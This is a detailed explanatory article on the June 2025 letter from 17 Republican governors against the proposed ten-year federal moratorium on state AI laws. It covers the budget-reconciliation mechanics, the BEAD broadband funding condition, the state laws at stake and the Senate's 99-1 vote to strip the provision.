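# The June 2025 Letter from 17 Republican Governors Against a Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws

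## The moratorium and the letter against it

On 27 June 2025, 17 Republican governors asked the leaders of the US Congress to remove a moratorium on state artificial intelligence (AI) laws from President Donald Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. The House of Representatives had passed a version that unconditionally barred all states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version made federal broadband money conditional on states observing the moratorium for the same period. Four days after the governors' letter, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

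### The letter and its signatories

The governors addressed their letter to John Thune, the Senate Majority Leader, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. They praised the budget bill overall and made one request, that congressional leaders "strip this provision from the bill" before it reached Trump's desk, because the moratorium would undo protections states had already written. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led the group, according to her office's *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*. Axios noted in *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* that she had attacked the moratorium in a Washington Post op-ed earlier that week.

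The other 16 signatories were Kay Ivey of Alabama, Mike Dunleavy of Alaska, Brian Kemp of Georgia, Brad Little of Idaho, Kim Reynolds of Iowa, Jeff Landry of Louisiana, Mike Kehoe of Missouri, Greg Gianforte of Montana, Jim Pillen of Nebraska, Kelly Armstrong of North Dakota, Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma, Henry McMaster of South Carolina, Larry Rhoden of South Dakota, Bill Lee of Tennessee, Spencer Cox of Utah and Mark Gordon of Wyoming.

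Ten of the 27 Republican governors at the time did not sign the letter: Ron DeSantis of Florida, Mike Braun of Indiana, Tate Reeves of Mississippi, Joe Lombardo of Nevada, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, Mike DeWine of Ohio, Greg Abbott of Texas, Phil Scott of Vermont, Glenn Youngkin of Virginia and Patrick Morrisey of West Virginia.

The ten Republican governors who did not sign the letter did not necessarily support the moratorium. Abbott had just signed a sweeping AI law, due to take effect in 2026, and The Texas Tribune reported that it would probably put Texas's access to the new federal money in jeopardy. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, called the moratorium "federal overreach" that would block bipartisan laws Texas had just passed. Abbott may have stayed off the letter out of deference to Trump or to Ted Cruz, the Texas senator steering the moratorium through the Senate,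 or because he saw no use in a group letter.

### Fitting a ban into a budget bill

Congress can override state law on a subject, which lawyers call preemption, by passing an ordinary bill. But such a bill usually needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation, the procedure Republicans chose for Trump's bill, lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority.

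The Byrd Rule limits that shortcut by barring provisions that have no effect on the budget, or whose effect on it is incidental to another policy aim. According to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), any senator may object to a provision, the presiding officer rules on the objection, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. The presiding officer relies on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who also reviews disputed text before it reaches the floor. Elizabeth MacDonough was the parliamentarian in 2025.

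The House version of the moratorium was Section 43201 of the bill that the U.S. House passed on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. A separate subsection, not tied to that money, directly barred state and local governments from enforcing for ten years any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce".

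"Automated decision system" was the broadest of these terms. It covered machine learning, AI, "statistical modeling" and "data analytics" wherever a program's output, such as a score or a recommendation, served "to materially influence or replace human decision making". Statistical modeling is much older than what most people would call AI. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, later warned in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the same definition in the Senate's text could block state oversight of insurance algorithms and utility rate models.

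The House did leave exceptions. States could go on enforcing any provision whose violation "carries a criminal penalty". IAPP, in *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, reported that the House added this exception, along with the words about interstate commerce, before the bill moved to the Senate. A state could also keep a law that met three conditions together:

- Its "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as licensing and zoning in a way that helped AI's adoption.
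- It put no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability and so on) unless the requirement came from federal law, or from a generally applicable law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way.
- Any fee or bond it imposed was reasonable and based on cost.

The word "and" joined these conditions, so a law had to meet all of them. Under a literal reading, a general consumer-protection statute did not qualify just because it treated AI like everything else, since its main purpose is not to facilitate AI. A state would have had to argue instead that a general statute does not "regulate" AI at all. *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, the U.S. Senate's late-June compromise, put an "or" between the first two conditions, which suggests that somebody had noticed the problem.

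### The Senate's broadband condition

Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, released a different text on 5 June that made the moratorium a condition on a federal grant. Roll Call reported in *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* that a committee aide said the Byrd Rule had prompted the change. A ban on state laws alone neither spends nor raises federal money, while a grant condition is at least tied to spending.

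Cruz tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, awards the money to 56 states and territories. Cruz's draft, which the Transparency Coalition reproduced in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), added $500 million to the program and allowed grants to pay for AI infrastructure as well as broadband. Under a new subsection (p), a state that did not comply with the moratorium could receive no BEAD money. Subsection (q) contained the moratorium, in nearly the same words as the House version.

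The draft dropped the exception for criminal penalties but loosened the one for generally applicable laws, which no longer had to treat AI and comparable systems in the same manner. It gave "a body of common law" as an example of such a law. The three conditions still applied together.

The draft was closer to the House's ban than its new form implied. Subsection (q) barred any "eligible entity" from enforcing its AI laws, and every state was an eligible entity whether or not it took new money. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, judged in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025) that this was still a freestanding preemption measure and unlikely to survive the Byrd Rule.

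Cruz's staff revised it again, and on Saturday 21 June MacDonough was reported to have cleared the new version. Axios (2025) reported that the text now called the moratorium a "temporary pause", although it would still last ten years. The revision reserved $25 million for "master services agreements", bulk contracts for AI infrastructure that the Commerce Department would negotiate for grant recipients. People familiar with the review told Axios that this set-aside had helped. Staff for the committee's Democrats gave the related reason that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) now estimated that parts of the section had a small budgetary effect.

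The revision also narrowed subsection (q) to bind only states to which the Commerce Department committed BEAD money after the bill became law. On paper, a state could therefore avoid the pause by taking no new BEAD money. MacDonough's ruling meant that the moratorium needed only a simple majority. Had she ruled the other way, it would have needed 60 votes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025).

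### How much money was at stake

Cruz's committee published the revised text on 25 June and said the pause would bind a state "if-and only if" it chose to take a share of the new $500 million. His argument depended on the federal meaning of "obligate", which is to commit money legally to a recipient, often long before paying it out. NTIA had announced in December 2024 that it had obligated all the existing BEAD funds. If the pause applied only to money obligated after the bill became law, it could apply only to the new money. A spokesperson for Cruz told Broadband Breakfast, for its article *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025), that the CBO had confirmed this reading.

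Cantwell replied that the text held the full $42 billion "hostage". In her memo she called the new money a lever, just 1.2% of the size of the program, for controlling the rest. Her argument turned on a clause elsewhere in the text that let NTIA "deobligate", or withdraw, grant money from any state out of compliance with the pause. The older money could then have come under the condition in three steps:

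1. NTIA withdraws a grant that it awarded before the bill became law.
2. NTIA offers the same money again. Legally this is a new obligation, made after the bill became law.
3. The pause applies to new obligations, so the state must stop enforcing its AI laws for the rest of the ten years or go without the money.

Cantwell used Utah, whose governor signed the letter, as an example. NTIA had obligated $317 million to Utah, which already had a law requiring businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI. She argued that Utah would have to certify compliance with the pause even if it wanted none of the new $500 million. Until it did, it could not pass any of its $317 million on to the companies building the networks, because the text restricted money obligated to "any other subgrantee" and no state had yet committed money to subgrantees. If NTIA withdrew the $317 million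 and Utah refused the new terms, the money could go only to states that had accepted them.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, reached a similar conclusion on narrower grounds in *The AI Moratorium*. They accepted Cruz's reading that subsection (p) covered the new appropriation and any future ones but did not freeze existing grants. But they found that the withdrawal clause "clearly and unambiguously" reached all $42.45 billion, since it covered grant funds without any limit on their source or date. A state that took even a small share of the new money and later broke the pause, perhaps unintentionally, could lose all its grant funds. A state that took none faced less risk, but NTIA could still withdraw its grant for another reason, such as poor performance, and the pause would apply when the agency reissued it.

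This seems the better reading. Cantwell's claim that the whole program would freeze depends on a broad reading of "obligated" that covers a state's own contracts with broadband companies, which is arguable, while the withdrawal clause needs no such reading. The drafting also counted against Cruz. Tech Policy Press pointed out in *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* that a simple cross-reference to the new appropriation would have confined the condition to it. And on the day the text came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BEAD, posted that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", which seems hard to achieve with an optional program.

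NTIA had obligated the earlier funding, but the Center for American Progress noted that no state had received its full award and that the agency still had to approve each state's final spending plan. NTIA could therefore have held up a plan until the state agreed to the pause, and might never have needed to withdraw a grant.

Bullock and Arnold also doubted that the pause was only a funding condition. Subsection (q) was worded as a prohibition and did not mention the Commerce Department, and courts have read similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act as allowing private parties to sue to block state laws. An AI company sued by a participating state could therefore probably have used the pause as a defense. In a companion piece, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), they argued that this separately violated the Byrd Rule, because a third party's right to sue is not a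 "necessary term or condition" of federal spending. MacDonough does not appear to have ruled on the point.

By 26 June the parliamentarian had reopened her review of the funding question and wanted a rewrite, according to senators quoted in Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who opposed the moratorium, called the move "unusual but wonderful". One person familiar with the matter said the problem was uncertainty over which funds the text covered. On 27 June she ruled that the provision could stay "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million", in the words of a Senate Democrats' release quoted in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz said that "the issue is settled".

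The Center for American Progress found that the text released on 27 June fixed nearly every problem it had raised about the older funds. Arnold and Bullock, looking at the version current on the afternoon of 30 June, thought that their objections still applied. Part of the difference depends on which states one considers. Broadband Breakfast, in *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025), reported that the Commerce Department could still withdraw BEAD money from a state that took any of the new funds and then violated the moratorium. Cruz's office did not deny this, but said that a state could lose BEAD funding only if it took the extra money.

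So Cruz was roughly right about states that refused the new money but wrong about states that accepted it, which would have risked far more than they gained. If NTIA had divided the new $500 million in the same proportions as the old fund, Utah would have received a little under $4 million and put $317 million at risk by accepting it.

The governors' letter became public on a Friday, later the same day as MacDonough's second ruling. After that ruling, the Byrd Rule was unlikely to remove the moratorium. Thune could still drop it from the Senate's text, or senators could strike it on the floor. A floor amendment backed by every Democrat would need four Republican votes to pass.

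## The governors' case and the case for the moratorium

The governors supported the budget bill and welcomed its tax cuts and its help in securing the border. They also endorsed "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance".

### The governors' argument

The Republican governors wrote that states had spent the past year passing AI laws that protected consumers while still encouraging the industry. The moratorium would stop those laws from taking effect for ten years while everyone waited for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. The governors also thought it wrong to bury such a large change in a budget bill. They believed that taking away every state's power over the technology "without a thoughtful public debate" was the opposite of what the founders intended.

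The governors agreed that AI was the next front in industrial competition with China, and pointed out that states had already barred companies tied to the Chinese government from owning farmland or property near military bases. But they did not think that winning that competition required Americans to give up their health or safety.

The governors ended their letter by asking Congress to let states be "laboratories of democracy". The phrase goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". One of the main disagreements between the two sides was whether state AI laws can be experiments of that sort.

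Sanders had made the same case more sharply earlier that week in her op-ed, *America Can't Wait 10 Years to Regulate AI*. She predicted that industry lobbying would paralyze Congress, which had also been slow to protect children from social media. Meanwhile, she wrote, Arkansas and other states would be "unable to ban AI child pornography" for ten years.

### The laws behind the letter

The governors described three Arkansas measures and one from Utah. Arkansas had passed all of its laws between February and April 2025.

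Act 159 amends a 2016 statute, named after the football coach Frank Broyles, that gives people rights over the commercial use of their image. The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1071* (2025), which became the act, added AI-generated pictures to the definitions of "photograph" and "likeness". It also added a definition of "voice" that covers simulations as well as recordings.

Act 927 contains what the governors called "basic copyright guidelines". Under the Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1876* (2025), whoever instructs a generative AI tool owns the output, as long as it does not infringe existing rights. Whoever supplies the training data for a model owns the trained model, provided that they acquired the data lawfully and have not signed ownership away. If an employee does either at the employer's direction and as part of the job, the employer owns the result.

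The act on the ownership of model training and content was the weakest of the governors' examples. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the act creates no specific rights or remedies, so it is unclear how an owner would enforce it. Federal law also governs copyright, which limits what a state can do with or without a moratorium. Digital Policy Alert's *Act Regarding the Ownership of Model Training and Content* (2025) gives the act's starting date as 5 August, so it was not yet in force when the governors wrote.

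Act 977, passed as the Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025), extended the state's existing crimes involving child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images that an ordinary person would take for images of a real child. It excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. It also exempts police investigations, and online services that test in good faith whether an AI system can produce such material. Sanders signed it on 22 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences* (2025).

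The governors described a ban on explicit AI images "of real people - especially children". That description fits another law, Act 827, at least as well. The act, which began as the Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1529* (2025), made it a crime to create or distribute a sexual deepfake of an identifiable person without consent. A first offense is a misdemeanor and a later one is a felony.

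Act 827 also lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of a prompt-based image generator for not having reasonable safeguards if somebody uses the generator to make an illegal deepfake. The victim can sue the developer too.

Since May 2024, a Utah law has required certain businesses to tell consumers when they are interacting with generative AI (Cantwell, 2025, *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*). Other businesses must say so if a consumer asks. The law also set up a state Office of AI Policy.

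### The supporters' argument

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a moratorium in 2024. He called it a "learning period", during which lawmakers could find out which risks were real before they regulated. One precedent he cited was Congress's 1998 moratorium on state taxes on internet access.

By 2025, supporters of the moratorium most often cited the cost of complying with many state laws at once. A company that sells one AI product nationally must satisfy every state where it has customers, and each state may define AI or "high risk" differently. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz's committee in May that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. The burden would be heavier for small companies. The American Innovators Network, a startup group quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business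 Leaders Voice Support*, said that startups on "a paper-thin budget" already found the patchwork of state laws "a complete barrier to entry".

Cruz also argued that if a large state sets strict rules and a developer releases the same model everywhere, that state's rules become national in practice. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, his staff wrote that no single state should have "the power to set AI rules for the entire country", because every American deserved a voice. This reply appealed to the governors' own principle of state self-government, since a voter in Arkansas has no say over what California's legislature does.

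Supporters of the moratorium also thought that the Constitution gave Congress the authority to regulate AI. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican whose office helped originate the House text, argued that Congress had to "get its act together" and use its Article I power over interstate commerce, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, similarly said that AI was interstate commerce "by nature", according to MeriTalk.

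Supporters of the moratorium also cited competition with China. Lutnick called the bill "non-negotiable for our national security" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, defended the moratorium as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws and stay ahead of China.

Supporters denied that the moratorium would result in lawlessness. Axios' *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025) reported that Cruz argued laws not aimed at a particular technology, such as consumer protection laws, would stay in force. He made the same point in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, a later release about another AI bill: "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI."

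### When a funding condition works as a ban

The governors wrote that the provision "would prohibit" state protections from taking effect. That was true of the version the House had passed, but the version pending in the Senate bound only states that took new federal money, a condition the governors did not mention. Cruz's committee described the Senate version as "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states".

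A condition on federal money works as a ban if a state cannot realistically refuse the money. The Supreme Court has judged such conditions partly by how much money is at stake. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), it let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it rejected what Chief Justice John Roberts called "a gun to the head", Congress's threat to withhold all Medicaid funding, often more than a tenth of a state's budget, from states that refused to expand the program.

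By this standard the new $500 million was a small inducement. It averaged just under $9 million across the 56 states and territories, and a governor who cared about the state's AI laws could have turned it down. If the pause applied only to the new money, "would prohibit" was an overstatement.

The governors' wording is easier to defend if the older broadband money, which averaged about $758 million per state or territory, was also at risk. That was much less than Medicaid funding, but the Medicaid ruling also depended on Congress changing the terms of a program that states already relied on. Stephanie Weiner, a former chief counsel of NTIA, pointed out in Tech Policy Press that none of the existing BEAD grants required an AI moratorium. She added that a state would have had trouble fighting the agency in court because BEAD decisions are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual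 basis for such challenges.

The Center for American Progress noted that the Commerce Department had already revoked its approval of three states' final BEAD plans. After that, state officials who had spent years on their plans might have complied with the moratorium rather than test the law.

The condition would have worked most like a ban for a state that accepted the new money and later decided to enforce an AI law. The state would have risked its whole broadband grant and probably faced lawsuits from AI companies.

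### Which of the governors' laws would have survived

The governors also wrote that the provision would stop states from regulating AI "in any way". This ignored the exceptions, which would have protected some of the laws they cited much more than others. The table gives the likely result for each law.

| Law | House version | Senate version, in a state that took the new money |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas Act 159 (likeness and voice) | Uncertain | Probably enforceable |
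| Arkansas Act 927 (ownership) | Little for the state to enforce | Little for the state to enforce |
| Arkansas Act 977 (child sexual abuse material) | Enforceable | Probably enforceable |
| Arkansas Act 827, criminal offense | Enforceable | Probably enforceable |
| Arkansas Act 827, lawsuits against developers | Blocked | Probably blocked |
| Utah's disclosure law | Blocked | Blocked |

Act 977 matters most here because of Sanders's claim about child sexual abuse material. The claim was wrong about the House version of the moratorium, which had an exception for criminal penalties. A House committee spokesperson told IAPP that the exception was included partly so that laws against this material could be enforced.

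It is less clear whether Act 977 would have survived the Senate version. Neither the draft of 5 June nor the compromise of 29 June contained the criminal exception, so the act would have needed the exception for generally applicable laws. There are good reasons to think it qualified. It amends a 1979 statute, the crime is the same whether a camera or an AI system produced the image, and it mostly punishes people who possess or distribute the images. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* listed general laws on child sexual abuse among those likely to survive. On the day of the letter, Cruz's committee also said that the program would not affect technology-neutral laws on child sexual abuse material.

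The drafting left a gap, because a law had to meet every condition in the 5 June text to be exempt from the pause, and Act 977 would have failed the one about facilitating AI. A defendant could have argued that the pause blocked the prosecution, although probably few judges would have agreed.

Even if one had, Sanders's sentence would still have been too strong. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws but not from passing them, and Arkansas had passed its ban two months earlier. Federal criminal law, which the moratorium would not have affected, also covers computer-generated images that look like a real child. Cantwell, who also firmly opposed the moratorium, accepted in her summary that states could go on enforcing criminal penalties for AI deepfakes.

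Arkansas's Act 159 is a closer case. Cantwell warned that likeness laws might be blocked because they "specifically call out AI". On 27 June the committee said its language explicitly preserved state authority over likeness. The 29 June compromise listed such laws by name, but protected them only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Bullock and Arnold thought Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices, would probably fail this test because its burden falls almost entirely on AI companies. Act 159 would have had a better chance, since it treats AI as one of several ways to copy a person's image.

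Utah's law was the governors' strongest example. Its disclosure duty applies specifically to generative AI, is not part of a more general rule and, in Cantwell's account, carries no criminal penalty. Act 827's provision for developer lawsuits is another strong example, but the governors did not mention it.

The governors were right that the moratorium threatened real protections, but some of their examples were poor, and they could have cited more laws from their own states. Cantwell's summary lists a Montana law that lets candidates sue over election deepfakes, and privacy laws in Montana, Nebraska and Tennessee that let consumers opt out of automated profiling. She expected the moratorium to block enforcement of all of these, at least where they applied to AI.

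### Debate and the founders

The governors' complaint about procedure had some merit. The Transparency Coalition found the moratorium on page 277 of a 1,038-page bill, and reconciliation limits Senate debate to 20 hours. Still, the moratorium was hardly hidden by late June, because members of Congress had been arguing about it in public since a House committee took it up in mid-May.

The governors' appeal to the founders is weaker as a legal argument, because the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce and makes federal law supreme over state law. It is less clear whether Congress may order states to stop enforcing their laws without making any rule of its own. DLA Piper, a law firm quoted by the Transparency Coalition, expected opponents to argue that this violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government.

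The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), when it struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorizing sports betting. It held that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. In the same opinion, it approved of the Airline Deregulation Act because that law's ban on state airline rules in effect gives airlines a right to operate free of them.

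AI companies would have argued that the House's moratorium gave them a similar right, and they might well have won. The Senate's version was legally safer because a state could avoid the moratorium by declining the federal money. The governors' argument makes more sense as a view about who should regulate AI than about who has the legal power to do so.

### Waiting for Congress

Both sides said they wanted Congress to act eventually. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told colleagues that "we have to have a national standard", but admitted that they had not yet agreed on one. The Consumer Technology Association and the National Retail Federation both argued that a pause would give Congress time to write a standard.

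But the text did not require Congress to pass a federal law, and the pause would have lasted its full term whether or not Congress passed one. The pause might even have made a federal law less likely. Companies that face many different state laws have a strong reason to ask Congress for a single national one. If Congress had paused the state laws first, some of those companies would have been content with no rules.

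Experience with privacy also favors Sanders's prediction. Cantwell listed 17 states that let consumers opt out of profiling, while Congress had still not passed a general privacy law. Supporters of the moratorium could reply that waiting makes state rules harder to undo, because agencies and companies organize around them. That is a fair argument for a pause, but not obviously for a ten-year one. A short pause would at least have put Congress under a deadline. Obernolte cited support from Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, who reportedly liked the idea of a moratorium but wanted a shorter time frame.

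### Costs outside the state

Brandeis's idea of states as laboratories works only if a state's experiment mostly affects that state. Utah's disclosure law more or less meets this condition, because a company can show a notice to users in Utah, or to everybody, at little cost.

Rules about how companies build or test a model also affect people in other states, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. California, for example, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. Part of Arkansas's Act 827 has the same effect. A California developer that wants to avoid a lawsuit in Arkansas needs safeguards against sexual deepfakes, and it is unlikely to build them for Arkansas users alone. Most people would probably welcome the result, but Arkansas would then be setting a rule for other states. Cruz objected to this, and the governors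 did not answer his objection in their letter.

It is harder to tell how heavy the burden was. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told PolitiFact that the supporters' argument relied on "a caricature of state regulation". PolitiFact found that most enacted state laws covered particular uses of AI in areas such as health care, government, employment and elections. These laws mostly bind the hospital or employer using the AI. In the statements that Cruz's committee collected, supporters did not estimate what compliance cost anyone. They were largely worried about laws that states had not yet passed or begun to enforce, such as Colorado's, which was due to take effect in February 2026.

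### Using AI and building it

The supporters' own material contained a possible compromise. The American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* recommended that states concentrate on harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave the national market to Congress. Most of the governors' examples already do that. A moratorium covering only state rules on developing AI models would have left Utah's disclosure law and most of the Arkansas laws in place.

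The moratorium's text treated a rule for the company that built an AI system the same as a rule for an insurer that used the system to deny claims.

The line would have been hard to draw in places. OpenAI trains its models and also runs the chatbot that a consumer in Utah might talk to. Colorado's law requires both developers and the businesses that use their systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. Act 827 makes developers liable for what other people do with an image generator. Some rules on use are hard to follow without the developer's help, since an employer cannot easily check a hiring tool for bias if the vendor will not explain how it works. Courts would have had to decide such cases, but far fewer state laws would have depended on their rulings than under the text before the Senate.

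## What the letter contributed to the Senate vote

The governors asked Thune and Johnson to take the moratorium out of the budget bill, and neither did. Senators removed it in a floor vote, less than a day after it had looked likely to survive.

### From Friday to Tuesday

Two days before the letter, Thune said of the moratorium, "I think there'll be some version of it in the bill," but added that feedback from senators might change it (Axios, *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations*, 2025). He does not appear to have answered the governors in public.

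On 29 June, two days after the letter, Cruz agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's most vocal Republican critic, to cut the moratorium from ten years to five. According to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*, the deal also exempted state laws on deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and publicity rights, which let people control the use of their name and image. Blackburn said she was "pleased", and Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025) reported that she had dropped her plan for an amendment to strike the provision.

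The exemptions covered only state laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and the ELVIS Act and the other laws Blackburn most wanted to save would probably not have met that condition. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that a comma separated the condition from the list of exempt laws, which suggested that it applied to every item and not only to the last one, common law. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* collected this objection and about two dozen others on Monday. The AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, called the deal "dangerously worse than the original version" because even long-standing common law would now have to pass the test.

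Blackburn withdrew on Monday evening. In a statement quoted by Axios, she said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She then filed an amendment with Cantwell, Ed Markey of Massachusetts and fellow Republican Susan Collins of Maine to strike the whole provision, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

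The Senate voted after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July, during the "vote-a-rama", the long series of amendment votes before final passage of a budget bill. The 99 to 1 result makes the opposition look far larger than it had been a day earlier. Axios reported that Cruz proposed adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, but that she asked for a recorded vote. Cruz then voted for the amendment, which removed his own provision.

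Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium. He had just announced his retirement and opposed the budget bill as a whole, according to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). The other senators who had supported the moratorium would have achieved nothing by voting to keep it, and would have gone on record against state child-safety laws.

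Republicans also had to consider the House, which had passed the bill by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had voted for it without knowing that it contained the moratorium, and had said in early June that she would vote no if the bill came back with the moratorium still in it.

### Four Republican votes

An amendment to strike the moratorium needed four Republicans, along with all 47 Democrats, to reach 51 votes. A tie would have left the moratorium in the bill unless the vice president voted to strike it.

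On the day of the letter, The Texas Tribune (2025) named four Republicans as ardent opponents of the moratorium: Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Together with the Democrats, they were exactly enough to defeat it. On Monday, *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's 'vote-a-rama'* (Gross, 2025) listed Hawley, Johnson and Jerry Moran of Kansas as likely votes against it. In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Tina Nguyen of The Verge counted only three Republican opponents that night, Blackburn, Hawley and Paul, which brought the Senate to 50-50 until Collins joined them.

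The totals below are inferred from these reports, not taken from a whip count, and they assume that all 47 Democrats would have voted to strike.

| Stage | Republicans against the moratorium | Votes to strike |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, before the deal | Blackburn, Hawley, Paul, Ron Johnson | 51 |
| Sunday, after the deal | Hawley, Paul, Ron Johnson | 50 |
| The same, if Moran also voted to strike | Hawley, Paul, Ron Johnson, Moran | 51 |
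| Monday night, on Nguyen's count | Blackburn, Hawley, Paul | 50 |
| Monday night, after Collins joined | Blackburn, Hawley, Paul, Collins | 51 |

So Blackburn's deal put the outcome in doubt. If Ron Johnson and Moran had both kept opposing the moratorium in its softer form, it could have failed even without her opposition. But it is unclear whether they would have, and Nguyen reported that the moratorium seemed to have the votes to pass on Monday morning. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, also saw momentum behind the compromise before Blackburn left it.

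Collins had been much quieter than the others, and Nguyen described her signature on the amendment as a shock. State lawmakers in Maine had already urged her to reject the moratorium, according to Maine House Democrats' *39 state lawmakers sign letter calling on Sen. Collins*.

### Earlier letters

The governors wrote near the end of a long campaign by state officials, much of it bipartisan:

- In May, 40 state attorneys general wrote to Congress against the moratorium.
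- In early June, 260 state legislators from both parties did the same, in a letter organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group concerned with AI's risks. The dates and numbers are in Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*.
- On 18 June, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, appeared with Blackburn and Cantwell to oppose it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*.
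- On 23 June, the attorneys general of California, Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey, Oregon and Vermont wrote to the Senate's leaders. Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025) summarized their case, which was mostly about privacy.
- On 25 June, Blackburn, Hawley and Paul sent Thune a letter of their own.
- On 26 June, six associations of state and local officials wrote to the leaders of both chambers. NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, was one of them. They also objected to tying any federal funds to a moratorium.

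Eight Republican state lawmakers also held a press conference on 26 June. One of them, Heidi Balderree of Utah, called the states "learning laboratories of the nation". The governors described the states in similar terms a day later.

Senator Markey had cited the letters from the attorneys general and the legislators earlier in June, according to IAPP's *Congressional pushback on proposed US state-level AI law moratorium increases*. The governors added little to the argument beyond their rank and party, since no earlier group of state officials had been both so senior and entirely Republican.

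### Competing accounts of the defeat

People who followed the fight gave several explanations for how it ended. Many of these explanations are compatible, because some cover why the moratorium was in trouble by late June and others cover why Blackburn changed her mind on Monday.

Axios put much of the blame on Cruz's decision to tie the moratorium to broadband grants, which let opponents warn that states could lose their share of the $42 billion program. This helps explain why some Republicans from states with large rural areas were uneasy, but it explains less of what happened on Monday, when the new complaint was about the exemptions.

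Advocacy groups probably influenced Monday's events more than the letter did. *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported that the Institute for Law & AI produced its analysis on Sunday night and that other groups passed it on to Senate leaders the next day. The article suggested that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without this work. She had been willing to accept a moratorium as long as it spared laws on children and artists, and she withdrew her support when she learned that it might not.

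Blackburn was the lead Republican sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill requiring technology companies to shield children from harmful material. Politico reported that she had made the deal partly in the hope that Cruz would advance the bill. After she left the deal, Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that her withdrawal had "frozen whatever momentum was left" for the bill. A flaw in the text that would have undone her main gain from the deal seems a strong enough reason to withdraw despite the harm to her bill.

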